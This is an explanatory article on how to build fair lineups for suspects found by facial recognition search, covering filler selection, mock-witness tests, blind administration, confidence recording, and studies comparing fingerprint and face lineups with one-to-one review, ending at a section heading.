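A description may also be too vague to use or may not fit the suspect, as with Callace's hair. Police should then choose fillers who share the suspect's significant features, according to US Justice Department guidance quoted by the University of Texas at El Paso (UTEP) in *Evaluating Lineups You Or Others Have Created*. Five men with full beards would have protected Callace much better.

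### When software chose the suspect

Choosing fillers who match the description is not enough when the suspect comes from a facial recognition search. The innocent suspect in the laptop experiments had only an average resemblance to the thief, but a search returns lookalikes, as Yuen (2024) points out in *Face Matching Lineups*. An innocent lookalike will stand out as the best match to the probe image among fillers who share only his age, race and beard.

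Simulations by Colloff and colleagues predict this danger. When an innocent suspect closely resembles the culprit, fillers who look unlike the suspect should make a false identification more likely. The researchers consider this risk acceptable because identifications improve overall. They argue that bright lighting also makes an innocent lookalike easier to pick, but nobody would hold lineups in dim light "to protect rare lookalikes". That argument is reasonable for ordinary suspects, but innocent people selected by facial recognition software usually are lookalikes.

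Police usually can't match fillers to the culprit, because they don't know what the culprit looks like. But when they have a probe image of the culprit, the organiser can run it through the software against photos of people known to be innocent, and choose fillers whose similarity scores are close to the suspect's.

To find fillers who resemble the probe as closely as an innocent candidate does, the organiser needs a collection about as large as the database originally searched. If a search of a million people returns an innocent man, he is probably about a one-in-a-million resemblance. In a collection of 10,000, the closest face will be roughly a one-in-10,000 resemblance and the fifth closest one in 2,000. The reviewers tested by Edakoth and colleagues rejected strangers at those levels of similarity far more reliably than strangers closest to the one-in-a-million level, so the innocent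 man would attract more than his share of mistaken choices.

A guilty suspect may still score far above every filler, because the probe is a picture of him. The organiser can't tell from the scores alone whether this reflects guilt or a shortage of good fillers, so the lineup record should include the gap.

Very similar fillers will probably be less of a problem for an image reviewer than for a witness, because the reviewer can keep the probe in view and look for a mole or scar that distinguishes one lookalike from another. If the probe is too blurred to show such details, different reviewers will tend to choose different faces. That disagreement would be useful because it would show that the image can't support an identification.

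### Finding faces known to be innocent

The people in a driver's licence database are not suspects, but they aren't known to be innocent either. If the suspect is innocent, a search of that database for lookalike fillers might return the real culprit. If a reviewer then picked the culprit, the organiser would record that correct choice as an error.

Fillers are safer if they could not have committed the crime, for example because they had already died or were in prison at the time. The organiser has to check custody records for the hour of the crime, since a prisoner may have been on day release. Colloff and colleagues took their fillers from American prison websites. They discarded 201 of their initial 529 photographs because the person did not fit the description, had a distinctive mark such as a scar or tattoo, or was not facing the camera.

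Prison photographs are also a poor source for some suspects. Most prisoners are men, so an organiser would struggle to find five close lookalikes for Angela Lipps, the 50-year-old woman in the Fargo case. Photographs of dead people would widen the range of ages, but many of the photographs would be old and look different from a recent licence picture.

Using photographs of real people as fillers also raises privacy concerns. Prisoners and the families of dead people may not have agreed to this use of the photographs, and a filler whom a reviewer picks could come under suspicion if the picture became separated from the record of the lineup. Identifying fillers by code would reduce that risk. But fair lineups for facial recognition suspects seem to require a searchable collection of perhaps millions of faces of people police have no reason to investigate. Computer-generated faces might avoid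 this problem, if reviewers could not tell them from photographs.

### Testing the lineup with people who saw nothing

To test whether a suspect stands out, researchers give the witness's description to people who did not see the crime, called mock witnesses, and ask them to pick the suspect from the lineup. UTEP's *Lineup Fairness as Procedural Safeguard* explains that mock witnesses should not be able to do this reliably if the fillers are good alternatives. In a fair lineup of six, each person should attract about one-sixth of the choices. Mock witnesses who read "full beard" would easily have found Callace.

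Effective size turns the choices into an estimate of how many lineup members are plausible. The calculation squares each person's share of the choices, adds the squares and divides one by the total:

E = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Suppose mock witnesses give the six members of a lineup 50, 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of their choices. The squares of these shares are 0.25, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.315. One divided by 0.315 is about 3.2, so the lineup offers about as much choice as one with three equally plausible people. The result would be six if the choices were spread evenly and one if everybody chose the same person.

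Effective size doesn't show whether the suspect is the person who stands out. Suppose 30 per cent of witnesses pick somebody when the culprit is absent, and their picks follow the shares in the example. The table gives how often they would pick an innocent suspect.

| Assumption about the suspect | Innocent suspect picked |
|---|---|
| All six members are equally likely choices | 5% |
| The suspect is one of 3.2 equally likely choices | 9% |
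| The suspect is the person with half of the choices | 15% |
| The suspect is a person with 5 per cent of the choices | 1.5% |

The last row shows a problem for the police, because fillers who fit the description better than the suspect may draw choices away from a guilty one. UTEP's *Lineup Fairness* warns of bias in both directions. A tester therefore needs to report the suspect's share of choices alongside the effective size.

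The score also depends on the number of mock witnesses. Chance makes the shares uneven even in a perfectly fair lineup of six, which would typically score about 5 with 20 mock witnesses and 5.7 with 100. An organiser who ran a small test and rejected every lineup scoring below 5.5 would throw away many good ones.

For a facial recognition lineup, mock witnesses should read a description of the person in the probe image without seeing it. If they saw it and mostly chose the suspect, the tester wouldn't know whether the lineup was unfair or the suspect was the person in the image. The tester can also ask another group, given no description, to guess whom the police suspect. This would expose a photograph that stands out, such as a licence photograph among five booking photographs or one with a different background. Colloff and colleagues prevented such differences by removing visible clothing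 and giving every picture the same background colour and dimensions.

Neither test can detect a resemblance that words don't capture, such as the proportions of a face. The organiser has to check for this by comparing similarity scores, preferably from different software, because the program that found the suspect may have overrated that face in particular. The effort matters because lineups in Yuen's experiment improved on one-to-one review only when assumed to be perfectly fair.

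### An administrator who doesn't know the suspect

An officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect can reveal it through a glance, a change in posture or a facial expression. The National Academies, the US Justice Department and the International Association of Chiefs of Police recommend double-blind lineups, in which neither the administrator nor the witness knows who the suspect is.

In a 2004 experiment by Haw and Fisher, witnesses more often made the choice the administrator expected when the two had more contact. Greathouse and Kovera found in 2009 that administrators who knew which person was the suspect got more identifications of that person when other conditions also encouraged witnesses to choose. Many of the extra identifications seemed to come from witnesses who would otherwise have picked a filler. This is especially harmful because it turns a visible mistake into apparent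 evidence of guilt, as happened when a detective steered the injured guard from another man's photograph to Christopher Gatlin's. Charman and Quiroz reported in 2016 that blind administration reduced both false identifications and witnesses' confidence in them.

England has an officer from outside the investigation run its video lineups, and South Africa also requires an independent administrator, according to Fitzgerald and colleagues' *Eyewitness Identification Around the World*. A small police force with no independent officer available can instead put each photograph in a folder and shuffle the folders, so that the officer running the lineup can't see which face the witness is looking at.

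An image reviewer can work alone at a screen, with no administrator whose glances might identify the suspect. A file name or an upload date still could, so the case manager should remove both and let the computer choose the order. *Eyewitness Evidence*, a training manual for American police, recommends placing the suspect at random because witnesses may learn that an investigator always uses the same position. It also advises against reusing fillers with the same witness when the suspect changes, since the new suspect may be the only unfamiliar face. An image reviewer might see several lineups a day and would soon recognise the fillers if they came from a small stock.

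### The warning and the option to choose nobody

Warning witnesses that the culprit may be absent can greatly reduce false identifications. In a 1981 experiment by Malpass and Devine, 78 per cent of witnesses picked somebody from a lineup without the culprit when the instructions implied that he was present. Only 33 per cent picked somebody when the instructions included a warning and a clear option to choose nobody. But a warning may also make witnesses who recognise the culprit more hesitant. Carlson and colleagues cite a review by Clark which found that such safeguards tend to reduce correct identifications as well as false ones.

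Remarks outside the official instructions can undo the warning. The National Academies give the example of an officer who tells a carjacking victim that police found a suspect in the stolen car, then shows the victim a lineup. For an image reviewer, the equivalent would be a note that the software had found a strong match.

Many people pick someone even after a good warning. Colloff and colleagues told all their participants that the thief might be absent and put a "Not Present" button under the photographs. In the experiment with fillers matched to the suspect, between 34 and 44 per cent of people still picked a face when the thief was absent. Only about 5 per cent picked the innocent suspect, because the other picks were fillers.

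An image reviewer needs the option "the image is too poor to say" in addition to "none of these," which means that the reviewer can exclude every face. If the form offers only "none of these," a detective may treat a reviewer's inability to compare a blurred face as evidence that the suspect is innocent.

### Confidence, recording and repetition

Witnesses should state how certain they are immediately after choosing, before anyone comments on the choice. The National Academies' account of Uriah Courtney's case shows why. The victim of a sexual assault said that Courtney's photograph was "most similar" to her attacker, that she was "not sure", and that she was 60 per cent confident. At his trial she said she would never forget what he looked like. Courtney served eight years of a life sentence before DNA evidence pointed to another man. The lineup was also unfair because the witnesses had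 described a goatee and only two of the five fillers had any facial hair.

Praise can create this false certainty. In a 1998 experiment by Wells and Bradfield, every witness picked the wrong person, but those who heard "Good, you identified the suspect" later remembered being more certain and having a better view. The guard who picked Gatlin got similar encouragement when the detective said "Okay!"

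Psychologists disagree about how far to trust even a witness's first statement of confidence. Wixted and Wells argue that high confidence is a good sign of accuracy if the lineup is fair, the administrator is blind and the witness has had no feedback, conditions they call "pristine". According to the Association for Psychological Science, they consider confidence informative only at the first identification. Critics reply that courts often can't establish whether a real lineup met the pristine conditions, so relying on confidence puts innocent suspects at risk. The 2020 recommendations, unlike the 1998 version, include recording confidence even when a witness chooses nobody.

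Image reviewers' first confidence rating should also be recorded before they learn which face was the suspect's. But a reviewer's confidence about a partly hidden face may be a poor indicator of whether the choice is correct, because in experiments by Barragan and colleagues, masks lowered accuracy but not confidence.

A video of the lineup lets a court check the instructions, the witness's exact words, who was in the room and how long the decision took. It might not change anyone's behaviour, but it preserves evidence if someone interferes, as the body-camera footage did in Gatlin's case. A timestamped screen recording would do the same for an image reviewer and also show which faces the reviewer enlarged or returned to.

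Police should not repeat a lineup with the same witness and suspect, or show the witness the suspect's photograph beforehand. The earlier viewing alone may make the face look familiar, and the witness may mistake that familiarity for a memory of the crime. According to the National Academies, identifications made after such exposure are frequently wrong, and witnesses are often overconfident in them.

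An image reviewer relies less on memory than an eyewitness does, but will still notice if a second lineup repeats one face among five new ones, and may stick to an earlier answer. Unlike a memory, a probe image does not fade or change when someone looks at it, so an agency can repeat the comparison by giving the same lineup to someone who has never seen it.

### Showing the faces together or one at a time

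Traditional lineups are simultaneous, meaning the witness sees everyone at once. In 1985 Lindsay and Wells proposed sequential lineups, in which the witness sees one person at a time. They thought that simultaneous lineups lead witnesses to compare the faces with each other, and that sequential ones would encourage them to compare each face with their memory instead.

Early experiments seemed to support the idea. Sequential lineups had a higher diagnosticity ratio, which is the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones, and many police departments adopted them. But the ratio also rises when witnesses simply become more cautious. The table shows three groups of imaginary witnesses who are equally good at telling culprits from innocent suspects (d′ of about 1.5). To keep the arithmetic simple, it treats the decision as a yes or no about the suspect.

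| Imaginary witnesses | Culprits identified | Innocent suspects identified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to choose | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| More cautious | 46% | 5% | 9 |
| Very cautious | 21% | 1% | 21 |

The very cautious group has by far the best ratio, although its witnesses are no more skilled than the others and miss nearly four in five culprits.

Supporters of simultaneous lineups prefer receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, a method from signal detection theory. Researchers first count only the identifications that witnesses made with complete confidence, then add those made with slightly less, and continue down the scale. At each step they plot correct identifications of the culprit against false identifications of the innocent suspect. The better procedure produces more correct identifications at the same rate of false ones. The National Academies reviewed more than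 20 years of studies that used this method and concluded in 2025 that simultaneous lineups have a small but consistent advantage.

Wells and other critics object that this analysis counts only identifications of suspects, and so treats picking a filler the same as choosing nobody. The difference matters to police, because a witness who picks a filler has made an obvious mistake, while one who rejects the whole lineup has given some evidence that the suspect is innocent.

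The sequential method also has some field support. In 2015 Wells, Steblay and Dysart published an experiment that used double-blind lineups with eyewitnesses in real cases. Witnesses who saw the photographs one at a time picked fewer fillers, but Palo Alto University's *Sequential Lineup Procedure Shows Advantage over Simultaneous* describes the differences as relatively small. Researchers can't be sure which suspects in real cases are guilty, and fewer filler picks could again reflect caution.

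Official bodies have moved away from a firm preference for sequential lineups. The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) described the question of which format is better as unresolved. None of the nine recommendations from the American Psychology-Law Society in 2020 specifies which format police should use. Their six authors included Wells, who helped invent the sequential lineup, and Wixted, a prominent advocate of ROC analysis. The National Academies' 2025 guide slightly favours simultaneous lineups, but the advantage it reports is too small to make up for poor fillers or an administrator who gives hints.

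These experiments tested memory, so they don't settle which format suits image reviewers. A reviewer can put each face beside the probe, so there is less need to compare the faces in the lineup with each other, but seeing them all together may help the reviewer ignore features the faces share.

In a newer procedure, witnesses report only how similar the faces are to the remembered culprit, and a statistical analysis of their reports determines whether there is a match. The National Academies describe promising laboratory results but want tests in real cases before police adopt the procedure. An image reviewer could adapt this procedure by rating each face against the probe separately, then viewing all six together and choosing one or none. If the suspect's rating was no higher than the fillers', the detective would have good reason to give the final choice little weight.

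## Lineup or one-to-one comparison: results and costs

A fair lineup takes a lot of work to build and is worth building only if reviewers make better decisions with it than with a single candidate. Eyewitnesses usually do. Yuen cites a 2017 experiment by Smith and colleagues in which 42 per cent of witnesses at showups identified an innocent suspect, compared with 10 per cent at lineups. Correct identifications rose slightly, from 62 to 68 per cent. The results are less favourable for people who compare fingerprints or pictures of faces, because fillers also make them miss many correct candidates.

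In an evidence lineup, also called the filler-control method, a forensic examiner compares the crime-scene sample with the suspect's sample and several similar ones from people known to be innocent. The examiner doesn't know which sample is the suspect's and may answer that none matches.

### Two theories of why fillers help

According to the theory of filler siphoning, fillers attract mistaken choices that would otherwise fall on the suspect. An innocent suspect in a fair lineup looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so most witnesses who choose someone choose a filler. A guilty suspect usually looks more like the culprit than any filler does, so fillers draw fewer choices away from him. Smith and colleagues argue that this difference is enough to make lineups better than showups, even if witnesses become no better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

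Wixted and Mickes proposed a different explanation in 2014, called diagnostic feature detection. Witnesses who see the faces together can ignore a feature that everyone shares, such as a beard, but witnesses at a showup may give that feature too much weight. If this theory is right, a lineup should increase sensitivity, and witnesses should identify more guilty suspects for the same number of innocent ones.

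Both theories come from research on memory. An examiner with one candidate can already study both samples at length, so they may learn less than a witness does from seeing other candidates.

### Hiding the suspect's fingerprint

*Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination* (Quigley-McBride and Wells, 2017) presented the evidence lineup as a way to hide which sample is the suspect's. An examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed may be more inclined to declare a match, but the confession doesn't indicate which print to choose.

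They published a fuller test in 2018, with novices as examiners. According to Yuen, incriminating information about the case could increase false matches. Fillers reduced false matches and slightly reduced hits. Participants with a lineup moved their mistaken choices to the fillers, as the siphoning theory predicts, but didn't reject more of the wrong prints.

Quigley-McBride repeated and extended the experiment in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* (2020), again with novices. Fillers again reduced both false matches and the effect of suggestive information. In a second experiment, participants used lineups only for verification, the stage at which another examiner checks a conclusion. This also reduced false matches and would require far fewer lineups.

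A lineup also fits naturally at the verification stage of a facial recognition search. As Yuen points out, the first reviewer can't have a lineup, because there is no suspect until somebody has chosen a face from the candidate list. The second reviewer could receive that face among fillers. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group recommends that the second reviewer not know the first reviewer's opinion, but it doesn't recommend a lineup.

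Fillers might help in court as well, where jurors sometimes must decide whether the defendant is the person in a video. In *Defendant-Culprit Matching*, Lauher, Moody and colleagues (2017) found that people made fewer false identifications when the comparison included fillers.

### Fingerprint lineups without a suggestive story

In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of fillers when participants know nothing incriminating about the suspect. Their first experiment used 347 American undergraduates with no forensic training. The second used 105 forensic science students, of whom 45 per cent had no training in fingerprint analysis and two had worked as fingerprint examiners.

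All participants watched a short training video and judged eight crime-scene prints. Some saw each crime-scene print beside only the suspect's print. Others saw it beside four prints, the suspect's and three fillers that were close non-matches. The suspect's print was the true match in half the cases. Participants had to choose a print or answer "no match" and could not answer "inconclusive".

| Participants, and whether the suspect's print matched | One-to-one: "match" | One-to-one: "no match" | Lineup: suspect chosen | Lineup: filler chosen | Lineup: "no match" |
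|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 347 undergraduates, matched | 67.7% | 32.3% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 20.7% |
| 347 undergraduates, did not match | 35.7% | 64.3% | 13.2% | 60.1% | 26.7% |
| 105 forensic science students, matched | 66.5% | 33.5% | 44.9% | 35.2% | 19.9% |
| 105 forensic science students, did not match | 29.9% | 70.1% | 9.7% | 53.1% | 37.2% |

In the first experiment, fillers cut false matches to innocent suspects by almost two-thirds, but also cut hits by more than two-fifths. When the right print was in the lineup, slightly more undergraduates chose a filler than chose the right print. The forensic science students lost fewer hits but showed the same pattern.

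These results fit siphoning much better than feature detection. Participants who saw a lineup were no better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones than those who saw a single print, and they accused someone more often. When the suspect's print did not match, undergraduates picked one of the four lineup prints in 73 per cent of decisions, but declared a match in only 36 per cent of decisions about a single print. Innocent suspects benefited from the lineup because most of the lineup choices were fillers.

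The lineups also seem to have favoured the innocent suspects, who received 18 per cent of the mistaken choices in the first experiment and 15 per cent in the second. An equal share among four prints would have been 25 per cent. With half the suspects guilty, a match to the suspect in the first experiment was right 74 per cent of the time with a lineup and 65 per cent without one. If the innocent suspects had received an equal share of the mistaken choices, the lineup figure would have been only 68 per cent. It could be lower still if the innocent suspects were lookalikes found by software.

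Fillers also made "no match" answers less reliable as evidence of innocence. Among the undergraduates, these answers were right 67 per cent of the time in one-to-one review but 56 per cent with a lineup. Choosing a filler was a slightly better sign of innocence than answering "no match" in a lineup, at 60 per cent. Among the forensic science students, "no match" answers were right 68 per cent of the time in one-to-one review and 65 per cent with a lineup, a smaller gap.

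### Feedback and overconfidence

Rath and colleagues had expected lineups to make participants less overconfident. Whenever participants chose a filler, they read on the screen that the print belonged to someone known to be innocent. Examiners who compare single prints rarely get such corrections, because nobody knows the right answer in a real case.

The feedback didn't help. In both experiments, participants with a lineup were about 28 percentage points more confident in their matches than their accuracy justified. In one-to-one review, the undergraduates' confidence almost exactly matched their accuracy, and the forensic science students were slightly underconfident. Participants who saw lineups didn't improve over the eight cases, even though they chose a filler in about half of them. Rath and colleagues think the task's difficulty outweighed the feedback, since people tend to be more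 overconfident on harder questions.

This measure understates the practical value of lineups. When the suspect is innocent, it counts a filler choice as an error, although police would recognise the mistake and arrest nobody. High confidence in a match to the suspect was a better sign of accuracy with a lineup than without one. Undergraduates who were more than 90 per cent confident in such a match were right 92.6 per cent of the time with a lineup and 75.3 per cent without. The figures for the forensic science students were 91.7 and 66.7 per cent, although in that smaller group the difference could have been due to chance.

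Confidence in a "no match" answer is harder to interpret with a lineup. In one-to-one review, it reflects how different the suspect's print is from the crime-scene print. In a lineup, it might reflect all four prints together or only the closest one, which may be a filler.

### Lineups of faces

Yuen ran the corresponding experiment with faces, using 541 Canadian undergraduates. Each participant compared 28 slightly blurred video stills with police-style photographs. Half the trials used one photograph and the other half used a lineup of six. The culprit was present in half the trials of each format. Participants had no time limit.

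Participants recognised the culprit 83 per cent of the time in one-to-one review and 65 per cent of the time in a lineup. In one-to-one review, they wrongly accepted 20 per cent of the innocent people. When the culprit was absent from a lineup, they chose someone 59 per cent of the time, but Yuen hadn't designated any of the six people as the suspect. The harm to innocent suspects therefore depends on how those wrong choices would be divided between the suspect and the other five.

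| Procedure and assumption | Innocent suspect chosen | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one review | 20% | .82 |
| Lineup, all six equally likely to attract a mistaken choice | 10% | .85 |
| Lineup, suspect is one of 2.89 plausible members | 23% | .74 |
| Lineup, every member is a suspect | 59% | .54 |

The 2.89 in the table is the average effective size of the lineups, calculated from the choices participants made when the culprit was absent. The sizes ranged from 1.42 to 5.01. Research assistants had tried to make the lineups fair by using fillers who matched the culprit's description and generally looked like the culprit, but the average lineup still had only about three plausible members. An innocent suspect who was one of those three would be slightly worse off than in one-to-one review. The last row comes closest to an ordinary candidate list, which has no fillers.

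Assuming that a lineup is fair can greatly improve its calculated results. Yuen also reanalysed older experiments in which people compared one face with ten others. In one of them, people recognised the right face 72 per cent of the time and chose a wrong one 26 per cent of the time when the right one was absent. For these same decisions, the positive predictive value is .73 if all ten faces are suspects and .97 if one is a suspect and the other nine are equally convincing fillers.

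Yuen argues that the fillers may have taken more choices from guilty suspects than from innocent ones, contrary to the siphoning theory. Hits fell by 18 percentage points, while false matches fell by only 10 points even if the lineups were perfectly fair. Positive predictive value still rose slightly because it depends on proportions, and guilty suspects lost about a fifth of their identifications while innocent ones lost half. The loss of hits matters more here than with eyewitnesses because people make more hits to begin with when they can see both pictures.

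### The rule-out procedure

An ordinary lineup discards information when the reviewer chooses a filler, because it records only that the reviewer chose a filler. Suppose the suspect is E and the reviewer chooses B. The reviewer may have thought E looked nothing like the person in the probe image, or may have hesitated between B and E until the last moment.

The rule-out procedure adds a step after the first decision. For every face they didn't choose, the reviewer rates from 0 to 100 how confident they are that it is not the person in the probe image. A rating of 95 for E would be useful evidence that E is innocent, while a rating of 30 would not. The reviewer gives these ratings without knowing that E is the suspect.

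Yuen measured how much this helped using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen guilty suspect will look guiltier than a randomly chosen innocent one, judging by the reviewer's answers. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. One-to-one review scored 0.85, the ordinary lineup 0.79 and the lineup with rule-out ratings 0.83. The ratings therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the ordinary lineup and one-to-one review.

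One-to-one comparisons also made it safer to clear suspects. When reviewers were at least 90 per cent confident in rejecting a single candidate, they were right 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for rejecting an ordinary lineup and 86.1 per cent for rule-out ratings. Earlier research on eyewitnesses found that the rule-out procedure distinguished guilty from innocent suspects better than showups did, but with faces on a screen it did not outperform one-to-one review.

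For this analysis, Yuen designated one filler in each culprit-absent lineup as the innocent suspect, rotating through all six. The scores therefore apply to cases where the innocent suspect stands out no more than the fillers. A lineup containing a lookalike from a database search would probably score lower.

### Would more caution do the same job?

A lineup reduces both hits and false matches to suspects, as does a stricter reviewer in one-to-one review. We can compare the two using the formulas for sensitivity and criterion. In Rath and colleagues' first experiment, participants who saw single prints had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.83. The table shows estimates of how many hits participants in each experiment would have scored in one-to-one review if they had kept the same sensitivity but adjusted their standards to match the lineup's number of false matches.

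| Experiment | False matches to the suspect in a lineup | Hits in the lineup | Estimated hits in one-to-one review with as many false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rath and colleagues, undergraduates | 13% | 38% | 39% |
| Rath and colleagues, forensic science students | 10% | 45% | 36% |
| Yuen, perfectly fair lineup | 10% | 65% | 70% |
| Yuen, lineup with 2.89 plausible members | 23% | 65% | 85% |

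For the undergraduates, the two methods would have produced almost the same results. The lineup did better for the forensic science students, but the advantage wasn't statistically significant in Rath and colleagues' own test. In Yuen's experiment, one-to-one review would have done better on either assumption. Compared with lineups with 2.89 plausible members, it already produced more hits and fewer false matches without any extra caution. The estimates rely on signal detection theory's assumption of bell curves, so small differences in the table mean little.

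An agency could get some of this caution by acting only on matches that a reviewer is very sure about. In Yuen's experiment, when reviewers accepted a single candidate with at least 90 per cent confidence, they were right 89.7 per cent of the time, compared with 91.7 per cent in a perfectly fair lineup. In *Confidence, Latency, and Accuracy in Eyewitness Identifications Made from Showups*, Amendola, Mickes and colleagues (2025) studied witness confidence at showups in a British laboratory and with police in two American jurisdictions. The National Policing Institute, which ran the project, reports that more confident witnesses tended to be more accurate in both settings.

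Asking reviewers how confident they are doesn't hide the suspect from them, though. A reviewer who knows about a confession may become surer of a false match, and an agency that accepts only confident answers would then accept it. Neither Rath and colleagues nor Yuen gave participants incriminating information, so their experiments didn't test what may be the best reason for using fillers. One-to-one review probably produces more false matches in real investigations than it did in these experiments, because real reviewers often know something about the suspect.

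### When a lineup is worth the lost matches

The choice between the procedures depends on how often candidates are right and how much worse a false match is than a miss. In Rath and colleagues' first experiment, a lineup lost 29.2 hits for every 100 right candidates and avoided 22.5 false matches for every 100 wrong ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1.3. If p is the chance that a candidate is right, the lineup therefore has the lower total cost when

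cost of a false match ÷ cost of a miss > 1.3 × p ÷ (1 − p)

The fraction p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds that the candidate is right. The calculation counts a filler choice as a miss if the suspect is guilty and as harmless if the suspect is innocent. It leaves out the expense of building the lineup.

| Share of candidates that are right | Predictive value, one-to-one | Predictive value, lineup | Lineup costs less if a false match is worse than a miss by more than |
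|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 24% | 0.14 times |
| 50% | 65% | 74% | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 94% | 96% | 11.7 times |

If police checked 1,000 candidates and 100 were right, the lineup would lose 29 correct matches and prevent 202 false ones. It would then be the better choice even for someone who considered a miss several times worse than a false match. If 900 candidates were right, it would lose 263 correct matches and prevent only 22 false ones.

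The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Someone who took that ratio literally would prefer the lineup until about 88 per cent of candidates were right. The ratio should depend on what police do with a match. A false match that leads only to a check of phone records wastes some time, but one that leads straight to an arrest can put an innocent person in jail for months.

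The multiplier of 1.3 comes from one group of undergraduates. It would be about 1.1 for the forensic science students and 1.8 for Yuen's participants with perfectly fair lineups. For Rath and colleagues' undergraduates, it would rise to 1.7 if innocent suspects had received an equal share of the mistaken choices. Under Yuen's less favourable assumption of 2.89 plausible lineup members, participants miss more guilty suspects and accuse more innocent ones with the lineup than with one-to-one comparison, so no weighting of the two errors can justify using it.

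When an agency uses lineups only for verification, the candidates are also more likely to be right, because the first reviewer has already rejected many wrong ones. If half the original candidates were right and the first reviewer performed like the undergraduates in one-to-one review, 65 per cent of those who reached the second reviewer would be right. A false match would then have to be about 2.5 times as bad as a miss to justify the lineup, assuming that the second reviewer did as well on these candidates as on any others. A police force that arrests people on the strength of a match could easily consider a false match that much worse.

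### Results from working examiners

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or other novices. Professionals might lose fewer hits because they are better at seeing why a filler is wrong. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* cites several studies in which fingerprint examiners outperformed novices. In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (2009), experts who received another examiner's supposed conclusions made four errors, while novices made 46.

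In 2020, Kukucka and colleagues published a trial of evidence lineups with working fingerprint examiners. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* summarises the result as more conservative decisions. According to Rath and colleagues, examiners gave more "inconclusive" answers and fewer "no match" answers with a lineup. An inconclusive answer can save an innocent suspect from a false match, but it doesn't clear them.

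The trial can't show how well experts would do with good fillers, because its fillers were too similar to the crime-scene prints. Huang's *Examining the Feasibility and Effectiveness of Fingerprint Lineups using Fingerprint Matching Techniques* reports that the researchers chose the fillers with the software that police use to search fingerprint databases. Some fillers looked more like the crime-scene print than the right print did. Examiners made more false matches when the right print was absent than correct matches when it was present.

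Huang, then an undergraduate supervised by Quigley-McBride and a statistician, had the opposite problem. Huang wrote software to build lineups from a public collection of about 1,900 fingerprints and sent five of them to Heidi Eldridge, a professional examiner. Eldridge found them far too easy, finishing one in nine seconds and each of the others in under two minutes. In one lineup, the ridges on all four candidate prints slanted the opposite way from those on the crime-scene print, so Eldridge could exclude them almost at once.

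Huang concluded that an expert's lineup needs a larger collection of prints, but that taking the closest prints from a national database makes the task too hard. Researchers would have to find a suitable range of similarity by experiment. Laboratories already have backlogs, and Huang thinks they can't spare analysts to build lineups for their colleagues, so the method probably depends on software that can find good fillers. For faces, Yuen calls for repeating the student experiment with police officers and professional facial examiners.

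## Adding a second reviewer and testing with known answers

Good fillers are hard to find, so an agency may be unable to build lineups for most of its searches. It can still have a second person repeat the comparison, which can stop one person's mistake from reaching a detective. It can also mix cases with known answers into a reviewer's ordinary work to learn how often such mistakes happen.

### What a second opinion is worth

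Suppose two reviewers each accept 30 per cent of wrong candidates. If they judge independently, they will both accept the same wrong candidate 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer instead knows the first one's answer and goes along with it four times in five, the figure rises to 24 per cent (0.3 × 0.8).

The table applies these figures to 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are right. It assumes that each reviewer, working alone, accepts 70 per cent of right candidates.

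| Who must accept the candidate | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| Two independent reviewers | 49 | 81 | 38% |
| A reviewer and a colleague who endorses four in five of the reviewer's matches | 56 | 216 | 21% |

The colleague in the last row adds nothing to the predictive value, because he endorses right and wrong matches equally often. A detective who sees two signatures can't tell whether they came from this pair or the independent pair. In a 2012 report published by NIST, an expert group warned that a badly run second check can create "a mere illusion of error reduction".

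Because the search mostly returns the wrong people, even two independent reviewers are wrong more often than right here, and they miss 21 of the 70 correct matches that one reviewer would have made.

### Do two examiners make the same mistakes?

Two people who never speak to each other may still make the same mistake if the pictures mislead them both. The best evidence on this comes from a fingerprint study that the FBI and Noblis, a non-profit research organisation, carried out after the Mayfield error. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave each of 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The non-matching pairs were difficult ones from searches of a database of more than 58 million people.

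The examiners declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, or 0.1 per cent. They wrongly excluded 7.5 per cent of the matching pairs, and 85 per cent of the examiners made at least one such error. Most had been unaware of ever making one. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* summarises a later study of palm prints that found a similar imbalance, with 0.7 per cent false matches and 9.5 per cent wrong exclusions.

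An average of 23 examiners saw each pair in the 2011 study, and no two of them made the same false match. On one pair, one of 30 examiners declared a match and 24 excluded it. Ulery and colleagues conclude that blind verification, in which a second examiner works without knowing the first conclusion, would have caught all six errors. However, six errors are too few to show that two examiners never make the same one.

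Examiners did make some of the same wrong exclusions. If every matching pair had been equally likely to be wrongly excluded, two examiners would both have excluded it about 0.56 per cent of the time (0.075 × 0.075). Ulery and colleagues estimate the real figure at 0.85 per cent, because many examiners got the same pairs wrong. One suspect's print was so distorted that 15 of 18 examiners excluded the right finger, so a second examiner would probably have repeated that mistake.

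Lookalikes from a facial recognition search may have the same effect. A face that fools one reviewer is more likely than other faces to fool the next, so the 9 per cent in the example is a best case.

American courts began citing the 2011 study almost as soon as it appeared. Its main figure, 0.1 per cent, is the share of non-matching pairs that examiners called matches. Zarwell and Dutton, in *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study*, misread it as one mistake in every 1,000 declared matches. The share of declared matches that are wrong also depends on how many pairs really match. In the study more than two-thirds of pairs did, and 99.8 per cent of declared matches were right. That percentage would be lower for database searches in which the right person is often missing.

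### When the second examiner knows the first answer

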